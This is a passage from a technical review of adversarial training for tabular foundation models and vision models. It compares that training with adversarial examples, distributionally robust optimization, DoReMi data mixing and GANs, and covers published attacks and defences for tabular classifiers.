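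A more direct measure is how far TabPFN falls behind the best conventional predictor on its worst dataset. The scores for each dataset give the following values in raw AUC:

| Benchmark | Largest shortfall, original | Largest shortfall, RAD-TFM |
|---|---|---|
| TabArena | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Genomics | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Engineering | 0.074 | 0.080 |

The largest shortfall shrank on two of the three benchmarks and grew on the other. On one sample of San Francisco police incidents in TabPertNet, TabPFN's AUC fell from 0.540 to 0.478, and its shortfall against the best conventional model grew from 0.199 to 0.261. These figures do not show a consistent improvement in the worst case, although a maximum over a few noisy scores is unreliable.

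Peroni and colleagues also count "leaps", datasets on which the trained model beats at least one conventional model that the original did not. RAD-TFM made 18 leaps on TabPertNet, seven on TabArena and eight on PMLB. The count does not subtract datasets on which the trained model falls behind a conventional model that the original beat. On anneal, a TabArena dataset about steel, the original TabPFN scored 1.000 and beat every conventional model. After RAD-TFM, it scored 0.992, behind the random forest and XGBoost.

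### Other limits of the comparison

The conventional predictors used their default settings. Tuning them would probably raise their scores and might reverse some of the gains, but it would not change the raw AUC difference between the original TabPFN and RAD-TFM.

The researchers fitted P to the training rows of the benchmark datasets, so RAD-TFM could adapt to those datasets, although the test labels remained hidden. It is therefore unclear how well a P fitted to one group of hospitals, for example, would work for another. RTFM improved on the original without this advantage.

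Neither paper reports how much its results vary across full training runs with different random seeds. The gains are a few thousandths, so this variation could matter, and outsiders cannot easily measure it without the code.

### Tabular models in late 2026

Both models that Peroni and colleagues improved have since fallen behind. Cheng and colleagues give the TabArena ranking as of October 2026, which has 99 entries, including some that are the same method with different amounts of tuning. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which rise as a method beats others on more datasets, and sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000.

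| Method | Rank | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 6 | 1,781 |
| Causilo | 7 | 1,780 |
| TabAbax | 11 | 1,676 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 14 | 1,577 |
| TabICL v2 | 16 | 1,561 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 25 | 1,410 |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | 36 | 1,359 |

The leading group also includes TabPFN-3.5 and Kumo Tabular, which NVIDIA (2026) announced in September. TabPFN v2 is now several versions old. TabICL v2 ranks 16th of 41 on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes datasets whose test rows come from later dates or different groups than the training rows.

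Rankings on TabArena change quickly. In May, Grinsztajn (2026) reported that TabPFN-3 beat every other model there, including tuned ensembles, by a significant margin. By October, at least 11 entries had higher ratings.

Most of these newer models combine changes to the architecture, the generator and the amount of training, so their rankings cannot isolate the effect of broader pretraining. Cheng and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training TabICL v2's architecture on data from an improved generator, with more varied functions and more realistic class frequencies. They also removed a step that distorted the labels in regression tables.

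| TabArena task | Measure | TabICL v2 | Same architecture, improved generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (13 datasets) | Elo rating | 1,688 | 1,916 |
| Regression (13 datasets) | Average gap to the best method | 6.35% | 4.11% |
| Classification (38 datasets) | Elo rating | 1,571 | 1,583 |
| Classification (38 datasets) | Average gap to the best method | 14.56% | 14.74% |

The gap to the best method is like the optimality gap, but measured on real datasets instead of generated ones. A better generator reduced this gap by about a third for regression but did not reduce it for classification. Peroni and colleagues tested their method only on classification. Most of TabAbax's advantage over TabICL v2 in classification came from changes to the architecture.

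*Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026) points to a larger benefit for classification. Mitra-v2 keeps the small network of the first Mitra model but trains on a much larger and more diverse set of synthetic data. It matches TabFM and is well ahead of TabPFN-3 on both classification and regression. Greater diversity may not be the only cause, because the amount of data also increased.

Foundation models still have weaknesses despite broader pretraining. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Foundation models were the strongest family overall, but boosted trees and tuned neural networks remained highly competitive, and the best choice depended on the kind of data.

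Some gaps may come from the generators' filters. Cheng and colleagues warn that rejecting generated tables with little signal could make a model worse on real data that are noisy but still partly predictable. An adversary could look for such weaknesses if its generator keeps these tables. Nobody appears to have tested RAD-TFM on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether it would still find useful gaps in them.

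### A protocol for judging a training run

1. **Separate the data.** Use different real datasets to fit P, to choose the checkpoint and to test the final model. Keep near copies, such as samples of one airline dataset, in the same group.
2. **Train the controls.** With the same number of tables, train one model on random settings, one on P alone, one with the adversary alone and one with both. Include fine-tuning on real data, and choose every model's checkpoint by the same rule.
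3. **Repeat the training.** Run each version with at least three random seeds, and use several test splits for small datasets.
4. **Use strong comparisons.** Tune the conventional predictors, include a current foundation model, and evaluate the foundation models with their usual ensembling.
5. **Report raw differences.** List the change in AUC and cross-entropy for each dataset, with a confidence interval that treats related datasets as one group. Use normalized AUC as a supplement.
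6. **Measure the weak end.** Report the average shortfall on the worst tenth of the datasets and count the datasets that became clearly worse. To avoid selecting for luck, identify the worst tenth on one set of test rows and measure the shortfall on another.
7. **Search again.** Run a new search of equal size on the original and final models, then measure both at all the weak settings found, using new tables. If the final model's largest gaps are no smaller, the training has not achieved its stated aim, even if the average AUC has improved.

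## Finding and repairing weak regions of vision models with renderers

For vision models, a renderer can replace the random causal model. Its settings include the camera angle, the lighting and the shape of an object, and each picture comes with a correct label because the program determines what is drawn. Many vision studies let the adversary maximise the model's raw loss, without baseline models. This is less of a problem than with tables, because a person could label most rendered pictures correctly, so the lowest possible loss is close to zero. The exceptions are pictures where the object is hidden or too dark to see, which the allowed settings should exclude.

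### Searching for faces that a network fails to match

In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) tested networks that decide whether two pictures show the same person. Such a network turns each picture into a list of numbers and accepts the pair if the two lists are similar enough, which for one network meant a cosine similarity above 0.298. The networks had trained on about 491,000 real photographs, and all were about 99% accurate on a standard benchmark of real faces.

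The generator combines FLAME, a 3D face model built from 3,800 scans of human heads, with a model of skin texture. In the main experiment, the adversary controls 62 parameters: 30 for shape, 30 for texture and two for the angle of the head. For each setting, the program renders two pictures of the same invented person, which the network should accept as a match.

The adversary is a policy-gradient search, like that of Shu and colleagues, but it changes all the parameters at once. Its policy is a normal distribution with a fixed spread, so the search moves only the mean. A run ends at the first rejected pair or after 200 iterations.

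The table compares the adversary with three alternatives. Random optimization also searches step by step, but with random changes to the settings.

| Network | Uniform sampling: failures in 1,000 draws | Gaussian sampling: failures in 1,000 draws | Random optimization: successes in 100 runs | Adversary: successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ArcFace loss | 1 | 7 | 7 | 51 |
| ResNet50, CosFace loss | 1 | 4 | 14 | 43 |
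| SE-ResNet50, ArcFace loss | 2 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| MobileNet, ArcFace loss | 0 | 2 | 4 | 42 |

On the first network, the adversary found 51 failures in 12,587 iterations, about four times the rate of uniform sampling, which found one in 1,000 draws. One failure is too few to give a reliable rate, but uniform sampling across all four networks gave the same rate, with four failures in 4,000 draws.

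The adversary compares less favourably with Gaussian sampling. At seven failures per 1,000 draws, 200 Gaussian draws would include at least one failure about 75% of the time, but only 51% of the adversary's runs succeeded. The same calculation puts Gaussian sampling ahead on three of the four networks. However, the Gaussian's standard deviation was half the width of the allowed range. Unless the program cut off extreme values, about a third of the draws for each parameter fell outside the range, which would produce stranger faces. Ruiz and colleagues compare efficiency only with uniform sampling, so it is unclear how much the learned search contributes.

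The faces that fooled the networks often had a long nose or a tucked jaw, which make a person look different from the front than from the side. Very pale or dark skin and asymmetric features also appeared repeatedly.

### Growing a region from one failure

Ruiz and colleagues then ask how far a weakness extends. Their algorithm works like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program:

1. Lay a grid over the parameter space around the failure. With n parameters, each point has 2n neighbours, one step up and one step down in each parameter.
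2. Put the neighbours of the failure on a list.
3. Take a point off the list, render it and test the network. If the network fails, add the point to the region and put its untested neighbours on the list.
4. Repeat step 3 until the list is empty.

The result contains every failing grid point connected to the first one through other failing points. Finding a separate region requires a new search.

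The method becomes impractical with many parameters. With 62 parameters, a region three grid points wide in every direction contains 3⁶² ≈ 4 × 10²⁹ points. Ruiz and colleagues demonstrate it with two parameters, one for shape and one for texture, and only one of the four networks had a failing region in that space. MobileNet looked the most robust on this two-parameter map, but 42 of the 100 searches over all 62 parameters found failures in it.

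*PoseExaminer* (Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2023) replaces the grid with a box, which makes the search feasible in 63 dimensions. It tests networks that estimate the 3D position of a person's joints from a picture, and counts an average joint error above 90 mm as a failure. First, 320 search agents look for failures in parallel and are rewarded for staying away from one another. The program then grows a box around each failure. It moves the limits of one joint outwards by a small step, tests several poses in the new strip, and accepts the step only if the poses are possible for a human body and the network fails on all of them.

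A box needs only two limits for each joint angle, or 126 numbers in total. It cannot follow a curved boundary, so it may leave out part of the weak region, but it includes few poses that the network handles correctly. When Liu and colleagues sampled new poses from the finished boxes, at least 98.7% caused failures. Even for PARE, the most robust of the four networks they tested, 75% of the agents found failures.

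### Planting a weakness in real training data

To check whether weaknesses found in simulation correspond to real ones, Ruiz and colleagues deliberately created weaknesses in two networks. They trained one without photographs of faces turned more than halfway to one side (side A), leaving about 440,000 photographs, and the other without faces turned that far to the other side (side B), leaving about 449,000. They then rendered 25 invented people from the front and at different angles, and used each network to measure the similarity between the front view and each angled view. The table shows how far this similarity fell below that measured with a network trained on all the photographs.

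| Angle of the second picture | Trained without side A | Trained without side B |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile, side A | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Facing the camera | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Full profile, side B | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Each network did worst in the range missing from its training data. The evidence is clearer for side A, because on side B the network trained on those angles also lost 0.10. Chance differences between training runs might explain this loss. It is hard to explain by the smaller number of photographs, since the other weakened network had about as many and lost almost nothing on side A.

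This is a stronger test than the one by Shu and colleagues, who planted their weakness by training on rendered images, because here the weakness came from real photographs and showed up in rendered ones. But Ruiz and colleagues varied the head angle themselves, so the adversary did not have to find the weakness. The test also does not show whether an arbitrary simulated failure would occur on real faces. Head angle is easy to measure in photographs, but Ruiz and colleagues consider it almost impossible to find a real face that closely matches a given simulated one in dozens of shape and texture parameters.

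### Retraining on the failures

Unlike the later study by Ruiz and colleagues, *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) retrained its network, a car detector, on the failures it found. Its generator pastes up to three cars onto a road background and has 14 parameters, including each car's position and the brightness. The program adds images that the detector gets wrong to the training set, retrains the detector and searches again. It also records the settings of each failure in an "error table". Restricting the search to patterns in this table raised the number of failures found in 10,000 tries from 103 to 329.

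Retraining on failures raised the detector's precision on a mixed set of new failures from 0.64 to between 0.77 and 0.80. Retraining with ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and blurring, raised it to 0.70. Failures also became harder to find. The first three rounds of searching took 6, 14 and 26 hours, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50. However, they deliberately trained and tested only on generated images, so the experiment does not show whether the detector improved on real roads. The toolkit *VERIFAI* (2019) later implemented the same scheme.

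Three later studies did test on real images. They also trained a control model on images generated from random settings, a control that the experiments on RTFM and RAD-TFM lack.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned pose networks on 10% rendered failures and 90% original training data, moving from easy searches to harder ones.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, let the adversary move the camera around 1,000 3D objects. For each object, they trained a neural radiance field, a network that learns from pictures of an object how to draw it from any angle. Their method, VIAT, solves a minimax problem over a distribution $p_i$ of viewpoints v for each object i:

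$$\min_W \sum_i \max_{p_i}\left(\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\left[L_i(W;v)\right] + \lambda H(p_i)\right).$$

The entropy H has the same purpose as the entropy limit in RTFM, but it has a fixed weight λ instead of a limit. Each distribution is a mixture of 15 normal distributions, so it can cover several weak viewpoints at once. Training used one rendered image for every 32 photographs.

Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, tested networks that label every pixel of a scene. Their adversary searches over the camera's position and direction in a simulator, and a generative network turns the simulator's label map into a realistic picture. The search rewards errors and variety. For street scenes, they added up to 900 of these pictures to 2,975 real ones.

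The table shows the results on real images. Higher is better for every measure except pose error. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover.

| Test on real images | Before | Random settings | Adversarial settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body pose, everyday scenes (error of PARE) | 81.8 mm | 79.8 mm | 77.5 mm |
| Body pose, dancers (error of PARE) | 99.2 mm | 95.1 mm | 87.4 mm |
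| Objects, ObjectNet (accuracy of ResNet-50) | 35.9% | 36.0% | 37.4% |
| Objects, MIRO (accuracy of ResNet-50) | 57.4% | 58.8% | 65.9% |
| Cars in streets (mean overlap) | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Mars terrain (mean overlap) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Adversarial settings did better than random ones in every row, which is good evidence that targeting weak regions helps beyond adding generated data. For body pose, random settings gave almost half of the gain on everyday scenes and about a third on dancers. The networks are several generations old, and larger models may have fewer of these weaknesses.

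The improvement on real images can be much smaller than on rendered ones. VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 9.0% to 59.6% on viewpoints that the adversary chose, but by only 1.5 points on ObjectNet. This gap may be due more to viewpoint than to the renderer, because most photographs do not show objects from their worst angle. On MIRO, which has pictures of objects from all around, the gain was 8.5 points. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed (85.6% before and 85.7% after).

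In the street scenes, variety was important. When Attaoui and colleagues removed the reward for it, the overlap after retraining was only 0.76.

### Driving scenes and diffusion models

Recent work often uses driving scenes. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds recorded drives as 3D scenes and adds a vehicle that threatens the car carrying the camera. One diffusion model proposes paths for the added vehicle, and another adjusts the rendered images so that the vehicle blends in.

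An adversary rewarded only for crashes could choose ones that no driver could avoid, just as one that generates tables could fill them with noise. Xie and colleagues therefore keep a scene only if the vehicle would hit the car on its recorded path and the car could have escaped by changing speed or moving sideways. They check that the escape stays on the road and avoids other traffic. Including this check in the search reduced the share of conflicts with no known escape from 15% to 1%. The check has a similar purpose to the optimality gap, but it only tests whether a good answer exists, not how far the model is from it.

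They fine-tuned three driving models on these scenes and compared them with controls trained on renderings of the original drives. The controls planned paths that led to collisions in 19% to 21% of the adversarial test, compared with about 2% of the original test. Training on adversarial scenes cut the collision rate on the adversarial test by roughly two percentage points, a relative reduction of 9% to 12%. In a simulator where the car follows the model's plan, all three models did best when 25% or 50% of the training scenes were adversarial, rather than 100%, though this test had only ten scenarios.

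These results do not show that targeting a model's weaknesses helps, because the adversary is designed to hit the recorded car and does not use the driving model. A control with vehicles added at random would show whether the dangerous paths matter. The adversarial test scenes also come from the same generator as the training scenes.

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests a driving agent on real images from 140 hand-picked segments of driving. After adversarial training in a simulator, the agent's path was 21.7% closer to the recorded one. This is encouraging, but a path can be closer to the recorded one without being safer.

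Weak regions found for one driving model may be of little use for another. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) reports that its search mainly found failures of a single driving policy and did not transfer to unseen policies. A developer would then need to run a new search for each model.

### When the failure comes from the renderer

A vision model can fail on a rendered image because of an unrealistic texture, a poor 3D model or a wrong label. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) compared a classifier's accuracy on objects rendered in simple poses on a white background with its accuracy on photographs of the same classes. The classifier recognised 17.5% of the rendered bowls and 84% of the photographed ones, but 100% of the rendered baseballs and 66% of the photographed ones. An adversary that could choose the object would probably choose the bowl, even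 if the fault lay in its 3D model.

Artefacts are more common among the failures a search finds than in the generator as a whole. Suppose a model has real weaknesses at 0.1% of the settings, and artefacts cause failures at another 0.5%. The simulation then agrees with reality at 99.5% of the settings, yet five out of six failures are artefacts. Good average agreement between rendered and real images is therefore not enough to show that the failures found are real.

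Restricting the adversary to plausible scenes helps. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes balancing danger and plausibility as the central challenge for driving scenarios. But rules about plausibility can also exclude real dangers. *RCG* (2025), which uses real crash data to make generated crashes more realistic, allows the threatening car to leave the road because this is common in real crashes.

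The most direct check is to compare rendered images with matched photographs. Liu and colleagues removed the person from each real image, filled in the background and drew a 3D body in the same pose with similar clothing. PARE's average error was 82.0 mm on the real images and 79.6 mm on the rendered copies. They also found real dancers in poses similar to some of the failures and saw similar errors, but these are selected examples. Comparing errors image by image would be more convincing, since similar averages can hide large differences on individual images.

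It also helps to compare a weak region with an ordinary one, as in this made-up example:

| Images | Accuracy at ordinary settings | Accuracy at weak settings | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered | 95% | 55% | 40 points |
| Matched photographs | 94% | 85% | 9 points |

The weakness is real, but the renderer exaggerates it. *Fail2Drive* (2026) uses a similar pairing within a simulator, matching each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same place with the same traffic. This isolates the effect of the change, but it cannot replace a test on real roads.

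### When rendered data make real accuracy worse

Retraining can do harm when the rendered images are too unrealistic. On Mars terrain, Attaoui and colleagues also ran their search on raw simulator images, without the generative network. This search found worse failures, with a mean overlap of 0.39 compared with 0.50 for the realistic images, but many of them probably came from the crude simulator. Retraining on the raw images lowered the mean overlap on real images from 0.49 to 0.47, although the median rose slightly. In street scenes, where the simulator was better, retraining on raw images raised the mean overlap from 0.71 to 0.76.

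Wrong labels are another danger. Attaoui and colleagues tested an older method that changes the weather in real photographs. No cars were visible in its images of rain and daytime snow, but the labels still marked cars there. A network trained on such images would learn to mark cars where none are visible.

Even realistic images can make a model worse on some inputs if they come from too narrow a region. When Liu and colleagues limited the adversary to a small range of easy poses, retraining reduced PARE's error on everyday scenes from 81.8 to 74.4 mm. This was the best result of any version, so a developer who tested only on everyday scenes would have chosen it. But error on dancers rose from 99.2 to 105.1 mm, and on the most extreme dance poses from 117.5 to 129.8 mm, which looks like forgetting.

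## Comparison with adversarial examples and distributionally robust optimization

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, like the panda that a classifier mistakes for a gibbon. The standard defence is to train on such inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry and colleagues write the objective as

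$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{u\in S}\, \ell(W;\, x+u,\, y)\right],$$

where x is a picture, y its label, u the alteration and ℓ the cross-entropy loss. The set S contains the alterations that the adversary may make. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the adversary may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Such small changes matter because their effects add up. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose a linear classifier rescales them to between 0 and 1 and gives each a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. If the score is the log-odds of the correct class, this lowers a probability of 0.70 to 0.47.

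The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the limit and repeats the step

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi\left(x' + a\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'}\, \ell(W; x', y)\right)\right).$$

Each step changes every pixel value by an amount a in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value that has passed the limit back to it. For CIFAR-10, the attack takes seven steps on each training image. The outer update then trains the model with an ordinary gradient step on the altered images. Danskin's theorem would justify this update if the attack always found the worst case.

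Each part has a counterpart in the generator method:

| Part | Adversarial examples | RTFM and RAD-TFM |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary changes | The values of one existing input | The settings that produce whole tables |
| Limit | Largest change to any value | Minimum entropy, or KL divergence from P |
| Label | Copied from the original input | Computed by the generator's rule |
| Quantity maximised | Raw loss | Estimated optimality gap |
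| Search | Seven gradient steps per picture | 100 black-box trials per round |
| Model update | Gradient step on altered inputs | Gradient step on tables drawn from Q |

The two methods also take the maximum and the average in a different order. An adversarial attack on images perturbs each image separately to maximize its loss, and the training objective averages the resulting losses. A generator adversary chooses one distribution to maximize the average loss over tables sampled from it at random, so it cannot select individual tables.

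Copying the original label to an altered picture is safe only while the alteration is small. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy with a limit of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With any limit above 0.5, an adversary can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. A generator's labels remain correct however far the settings move, so its adversary can explore very different data. But the labels may become unpredictable, so Peroni and colleagues maximise the gap instead of the loss.

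The evidence that the search works is much better for images than for generators. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. A much worse alteration could still exist, but gradient methods would seldom find it. The equivalent test for a generator adversary would repeat the search many times on a frozen model and compare the largest gaps. Peroni and colleagues report no such test, and with only 100 trials each, different searches might well give different results.

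### Known groups and noisy losses

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model for the worst data distribution in an allowed set. RTFM and RAD-TFM are examples, since their adversary may choose any Q within its limit. In group DRO, the data come in known groups, such as patients from different hospitals, and the objective is

$$\min_W \max_{\alpha} \sum_i \alpha_i L_i(W),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on group i and the weights α sum to 1. A common optimiser changes α gradually. After each batch, it multiplies every $\alpha_i$ by $e^{\eta L_i}$, rescales the weights and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The weights therefore depend on the losses from all earlier steps, as in Chen and colleagues' method.

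Group DRO needs no search because the data is already divided into groups. However, it can find only weaknesses that coincide with those groups, and a small group may have too few examples to learn from. With a generator, the adversary has to search the parameter space for a weak region, but the generator can supply unlimited data from any region.

Raw loss causes the same problem here as in a generator. For example, suppose a language model trains on three kinds of text, with equal starting weights and η = 1. The table shows the weights after five updates if the losses stay the same.

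| Text | Model's loss | Reference model's loss | Weight from raw loss | Weight from excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passwords | 4.0 | 4.0 | 99.3% | 6.7% |
| Web pages | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.7% | 82.1% |
| Multiplication tables | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 11.1% |

Nobody can predict a random password, so its loss never falls and its weight keeps growing. Subtracting a reference model's loss removes most of this unavoidable loss and moves the weight to the web pages, where the model can improve.

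### DoReMi and excess loss

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use excess loss to choose the mixture of text for training a language model. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on its loss in excess of the reference model's. Average the group weights over the whole run.
3. Train a large model in the ordinary way on text drawn according to the average weights.

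Excess loss is the closest counterpart of the optimality gap, but it is measured against a single reference model with the same architecture as the proxy. It can show where the proxy does worse than an ordinarily trained model, but not where both models are weak. The frozen original model that RTFM adds to its baselines has a similar limitation, whereas the boosted trees and other conventional predictors can reveal shared weaknesses.

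Because the optimiser needs non-negative losses, DoReMi sets the excess to zero on every token where the proxy's loss is lower than the reference's. This creates a bias similar to the one from taking the lowest baseline loss on each table. If the proxy's loss is 0.2 higher than the reference's on half of the tokens and 0.2 lower on the rest, the true average excess is 0, but the measured average is 0.1.

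The main experiment used small models with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture for one with 8 billion. Training the small models took 8% of the compute needed for the large one. On The Pile, a dataset with 22 kinds of text, the share of its main collection of web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of medical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. The large model's average accuracy on five language tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and it reached the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Its loss fell on all 22 kinds of text, including those whose share shrank, and the highest loss among the 22 fell from 1.71 to 1.46.

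The effect was smaller on a dataset with eight kinds of text. One round of DoReMi gave about the same accuracy as equal weights. A second round, which used the first round's weights to train its reference model, matched the accuracy of weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

Xie and colleagues also ran the method with the proxy's raw loss, which favours the hardest text, and got lower average accuracy than with excess loss. This indirectly supports RTFM's choice of a gap over raw loss.

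With 1 billion parameters, the proxy, which was trained directly against an adversary, did worse than an ordinary model on all 22 kinds of text. But a new model of the same size, trained on text drawn according to the average group weights from the proxy's training, beat the ordinary model on 19. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying the loss by a weight works less well than drawing more text from the favoured groups. RTFM and RAD-TFM already draw more tables from the favoured settings, but they keep the model that was trained while Q was changing. A new model trained on the average of Q over all rounds might do better.

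Later tests of DoReMi gave mixed results. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) tried two sets of DoReMi weights on The Pile. One lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, by 2.6% compared with the default mixture, and the other gave no improvement. The paper concludes that the weights transfer poorly between models. Adjusting the mixture while the main model trained gave a perplexity 2.4% lower than the better set of DoReMi weights did.

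*Aioli* (2024) compared DoReMi with drawing equally from every group on six combinations of text. DoReMi was slightly better on three and worse on the other three. Its worst result was on a mixture of web pages, GitHub code and Wikipedia, where perplexity was 48.5, compared with 41.6 for equal sampling.

In *DataFlex* (2026), DoReMi lowered the loss of a 3-billion-parameter model from 3.409 to 3.358, a drop of about 5% in perplexity. It also raised accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, from 25.2% to 25.6%, but this gain means little because guessing scores 25%.

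Poor transfer between models should matter less for RTFM and RAD-TFM, which search for weaknesses in the same model they train. The failures in *Aioli* are more relevant, since they show that a mixture chosen by excess loss can perform worse than equal shares. The lack of a control with random settings therefore matters more.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains a generator against an opponent, but there the generator is the product. The generator G turns random noise z into artificial examples, and a second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an example is real. The original objective is

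$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right].$$

In a generative adversarial network, the generator improves by making its examples harder to distinguish from real ones. After training, developers usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator. When the generator is used as an adversary to train a predictor, they keep the predictor. The artificial tables are useful if they improve the predictor, whether or not they look real.

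Peroni and colleagues call APT's training "GAN-style", presumably because the generators and the predictor update their weights in opposite directions. But APT has no discriminator, and its generators are trained to increase the prediction loss, not to produce realistic tables. RAD-TFM does make its tables more realistic, through the reference distribution P, but it compares them with real tables using 64 fixed statistics instead of a trained network. Earlier GANs for tables typically imitated a single dataset, whereas P describes a collection of datasets.

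### Problems that carry over

The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the main challenges of training on altered inputs as catastrophic overfitting, fairness, performance trade-offs and training time.

The best-known trade-off of adversarial training is lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Mądry and colleagues' network was 95.2% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 87.3% accurate after adversarial training. Under the strongest attack they tried, the adversarially trained network still classified 45.8% of images correctly.

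Adversarial training over a generator's parameters need not reduce accuracy on ordinary data in the way that training on adversarial examples can. To resist altered pictures, a network must give the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood of each picture, even if faint details would help it classify unaltered ones. A tabular model can often infer the kind of table from its columns, and could treat each kind differently. There is still a trade-off when the labelled rows fit several rules, because the model then has to favour the rules that were common in training. A trade-off also arises when the network is too small. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up assigning every picture to the same class.

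This drawback has mostly not appeared in tests of generator adversaries. Average scores on real data rose in most of the tabular experiments, and Ruan and colleagues' training hardly changed accuracy on ordinary photographs.

In robust overfitting, a network keeps improving against attacks on its training inputs while getting worse against attacks on new ones. When a generator supplies new tables in every batch, the greater risk is that the model specialises in the regions that Q favours, much as PARE did with easy poses in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Peroni and colleagues do not report their model's loss outside those regions.

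A weak search can make a model look safer than it is. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a single-step attack with a large perturbation limit, the networks learned to resist that attack but not PGD. Even with PGD, a more extensive search lowered the measured accuracy of an adversarially trained network on MNIST handwritten digits from 93.2% (40 steps from one starting point) to 89.3% (100 steps from 20 starting points).

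None of the papers on RTFM, RAD-TFM or APT reports testing the finished model with a stronger search than the one used in training. For tabular models, it is therefore unknown whether the training eliminates weak regions or moves them to places the training search rarely reaches.

### Two meanings of "robust"

The "robust" in RTFM's name means that the model should do well on many kinds of table. In security, a robust model still gives the correct answer when someone alters an input to deceive it. For example, a fraudster might adjust the details of a loan application until the model approves it. RTFM's adversary never alters a row in this way, so a model that does well on many kinds of table may still be vulnerable to such attacks.

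*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto et al., 2025) tests the second kind by attacking TabPFN v2 and TabICL on data about consumer credit, phishing websites and survival in intensive care. The attacker knows the network's weights and the labelled rows but may alter only the row to be predicted. The altered row must also satisfy constraints on the data; for example, a salary cannot be negative. The full attack starts with gradient steps adapted from PGD, then runs a slower genetic search.

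They compared two defences. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the network's weights by training on altered rows. Adversarial in-context learning leaves the weights alone and changes the labelled rows that the network receives:

1. Divide the labelled rows into five parts.
2. Attack the rows in one part, using the other four as the network's labelled rows.
3. Replace the attacked rows with their altered versions, keeping the correct labels.
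4. Do the same for the other parts, then repeat with new divisions for up to 20 passes, always starting each alteration from the original row.

The table shows the percentage of positive-class rows that each model classified correctly before and after the full attack. STG is a neural network designed for tabular data.

| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
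| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| TabPFN v2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabPFN v2, fine-tuned | 62.7 → 12.0 | 97.2 → 31.2 | 73.3 → 31.1 |
| TabPFN v2, altered labelled rows | 60.4 → 41.2 | 96.2 → 69.4 | 70.7 → 51.5 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| TabICL, fine-tuned | 54.4 → 20.4 | 96.6 → 22.6 | 71.6 → 32.2 |
| TabICL, altered labelled rows | 60.3 → 39.6 | 97.3 → 75.6 | 76.2 → 54.7 |

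The foundation models were far more vulnerable than STG but about as vulnerable as XGBoost. Altering the labelled rows helped much more than fine-tuning and lowered AUC on unaltered data by at most 0.004. Specialised networks did even better after adversarial training, with the best reaching 69.9% on credit, 91.8% on phishing and 66.6% on intensive care.

Attacks do less damage when the attacker has less labelled data. TabPFN v2 correctly classified 46.0% of the positive rows when Djilani and colleagues designed the attack with a tenth of the labelled credit rows, but 9.2% when they used all the labelled rows.

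The choice of attack during training mattered here too. On the phishing data, TabPFN with a defence built using the gradient steps alone classified 94.7% of the positive rows correctly against those steps, but only 25.9% against the full attack, almost the same as with no defence. The results for the stronger defence may also be too favourable, because the main tests ran the genetic search for only 100 iterations. On undefended models, extending the search from 50 to 200 iterations more than halved the phishing score.

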